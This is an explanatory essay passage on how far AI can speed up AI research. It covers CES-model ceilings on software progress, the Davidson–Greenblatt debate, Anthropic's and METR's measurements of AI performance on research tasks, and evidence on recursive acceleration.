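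Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computation available for experiments, and L is the amount of thinking that people and AI put into research. The weight α is the importance of experiments, and ρ (rho) describes how easily thinking can replace them. Let K, L and Y equal 1 today, and α equal 0.5.

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With unlimited thinking and the same computation for experiments, only the first term remains, so the pace can't exceed

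Y_max = 0.5^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

The ceiling is 32 times today's pace (2⁵) at ρ = −0.2 and 4 times (2²) at ρ = −0.5. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes Y = √(K × L), which has no ceiling.

| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the thinking | Pace with 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |

At ρ = −0.5, the first thousandfold increase in thinking brings nearly all the possible gain, and the next thousandfold adds only about 6 per cent. The ceiling also depends heavily on the weight given to experiments. At ρ = −0.2, it would fall from 32 to about 4 with a weight of 0.75, and rise to 1,024 with a weight of 0.25.

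### Davidson and Greenblatt on the ceiling

Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the acceleration to between about 2 and 100 times. Davidson expects AI research to fall between −0.2 and 0, partly because the economic studies usually compare situations where the ratio of labour to capital differs by only about a factor of two. He calls extending the formula to a millionfold increase in thinking heroic. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers rather than smarter ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

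Davidson also argues that software progress lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, they can run twice as many experiments on such models. A sceptic could object that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models. Davidson replies that companies have been able to run fewer and fewer of these over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of computation, yet progress did not slow.

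This reply is weaker if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of the measured efficiency gain depended on larger training runs, since progress may have continued only because models kept growing. Davidson also argues that a ceiling below tenfold is implausible. This mostly restates the conclusion, although he bases it on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help.

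Greenblatt objected to the formula itself. The computation available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while the amount of human work on frontier AI grew by only three or four. If ρ were strongly negative, the shortage of human work would have made extra chips nearly useless, but companies have kept spending heavily on them. Davidson accepted this as a strong objection to the simple model, but thought it was weaker if K stood for the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which has changed far less.

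Greenblatt also imagines a company with as many chips as OpenAI, but whose researchers think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. He thinks it might progress about ten times more slowly. If so, it would be a strange coincidence for better and faster thinking to stop helping just above the level of today's researchers. Davidson found this the strongest argument against a low ceiling, but not a decisive one. Researchers at today's companies say they want more computation, so a lack of it for experiments already holds them back, whereas the slow researchers would have more than they could use.

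Davidson and Houlden report five AI researchers' estimates of the effect of replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. This would multiply the amount of thinking by 900. Their answers imply that software progress would be about 10 times as fast, which is what the CES formula gives at ρ = −0.2. But when the interviewer asked about each source of improvement separately, the answers implied it would be 28 times as fast. Nobody has worked with 900 times as much help, so these are guesses, and they depend on how the interviewer asks the question.

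### AI on research tasks

Direct tests show AI can already beat skilled people at some research tasks. When Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks for the code to run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

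Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code is, so a 52-fold gain here doesn't mean the company can train its real models 52 times as fast. The comparison with people is more informative, but it doesn't show what the researcher could achieve in a month.

The test doesn't hold computation equal either. A brain performs 1.4e19 to 2.9e19 operations in four to eight hours, by Carlsmith's central estimate. A language model of the size assumed for the persuasion experiments could read and write roughly 7 million to 140 million words or parts of words with that much computation. Claude may well have used less, but Anthropic gives no figure. Both sides also need computation to run and time the code.

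In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The measurable ceiling for this task was the strong model's performance when it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers took about a week to close 23 per cent of the gap between the weak model's own performance and that ceiling. The agents closed 97 per cent, but they worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computation, enough to buy nearly 14,000 hours of one brain's computation at the H100 price given earlier. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

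Claude does less well at improving on good decisions. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had decided well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

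### Equal budgets in dollars

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared how much it costs people and AI to make progress in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. METR interviewed two frequent contributors and estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement takes people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave AI agents the best program from March 2026 and measured how much they improved it as their spending rose.

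METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which people become more cost-effective than the agent. Its estimates ranged from zero to $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation in the timings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but both ran out of useful ideas sooner than people would have with a larger budget. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

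These results look much worse for AI than Anthropic's 52-fold gain, but the starting points were very different. By some measures, people had already made NanoGPT training 700 times as efficient as the original method for GPT-2, so the easy improvements were gone. An AI can therefore far outperform a person on code that nobody has optimised and still add little to code that experts have worked on for years.

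Equal spending is a fairer comparison than equal time, but it doesn't mean equal computation. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most agent runs, partly because the agents had continuous access to expensive chips and probably used them inefficiently. METR's human figure counts only labour. At that rate, $2,500 pays for 16 hours of one researcher's work, while the same money would rent an H100 for about 1,900 hours at the earlier price.

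### Is AI research speeding up?

Faster progress can in turn produce AIs that are better at research, which speed up progress again. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong this effect must be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to the index.

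Past growth suggests that doubling research effort roughly doubles the efficiency of AI algorithms. Acceleration would therefore sustain itself only if a tenfold increase in AI's effective compute raised total research effort at least tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at about 15 per cent more effort for each point on the index. On Greenblatt's conversion, a tenfold increase provides only 3.75 times as much thinking, so the AI's greater ability would have to multiply research effort by another 2.7, or by more if experiments limit progress.

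To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's employees said Claude made them about four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, below the threshold of 15 per cent. The survey probably exaggerates the gain, but the effect per point seems to be increasing. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the researchers call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

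In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This share doesn't show how much faster the work became. Anthropic had by then found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research.

METR reached a more dramatic conclusion in November, after investigating inside Anthropic for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive.

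METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Allowing for other sources of error, it thought the true pace could be 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. In the published version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

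The new figures can't settle the dispute about the ceiling. Even if AI multiplied the amount of thinking by 12, the CES formula would predict software progress 3.5 times as fast at ρ = 0, 3.0 times at ρ = −0.2 and 2.4 times at ρ = −0.5. These differences are small compared with METR's uncertainty, and become large only when thinking increases hundreds or thousands of times.

The faster pace also comes with a large increase in computation for AI workers. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's acceleration is likewise measured against the company's own past, when it had fewer chips and weaker models, so we can't use it to work out how much research a machine could do with the computation of one brain.
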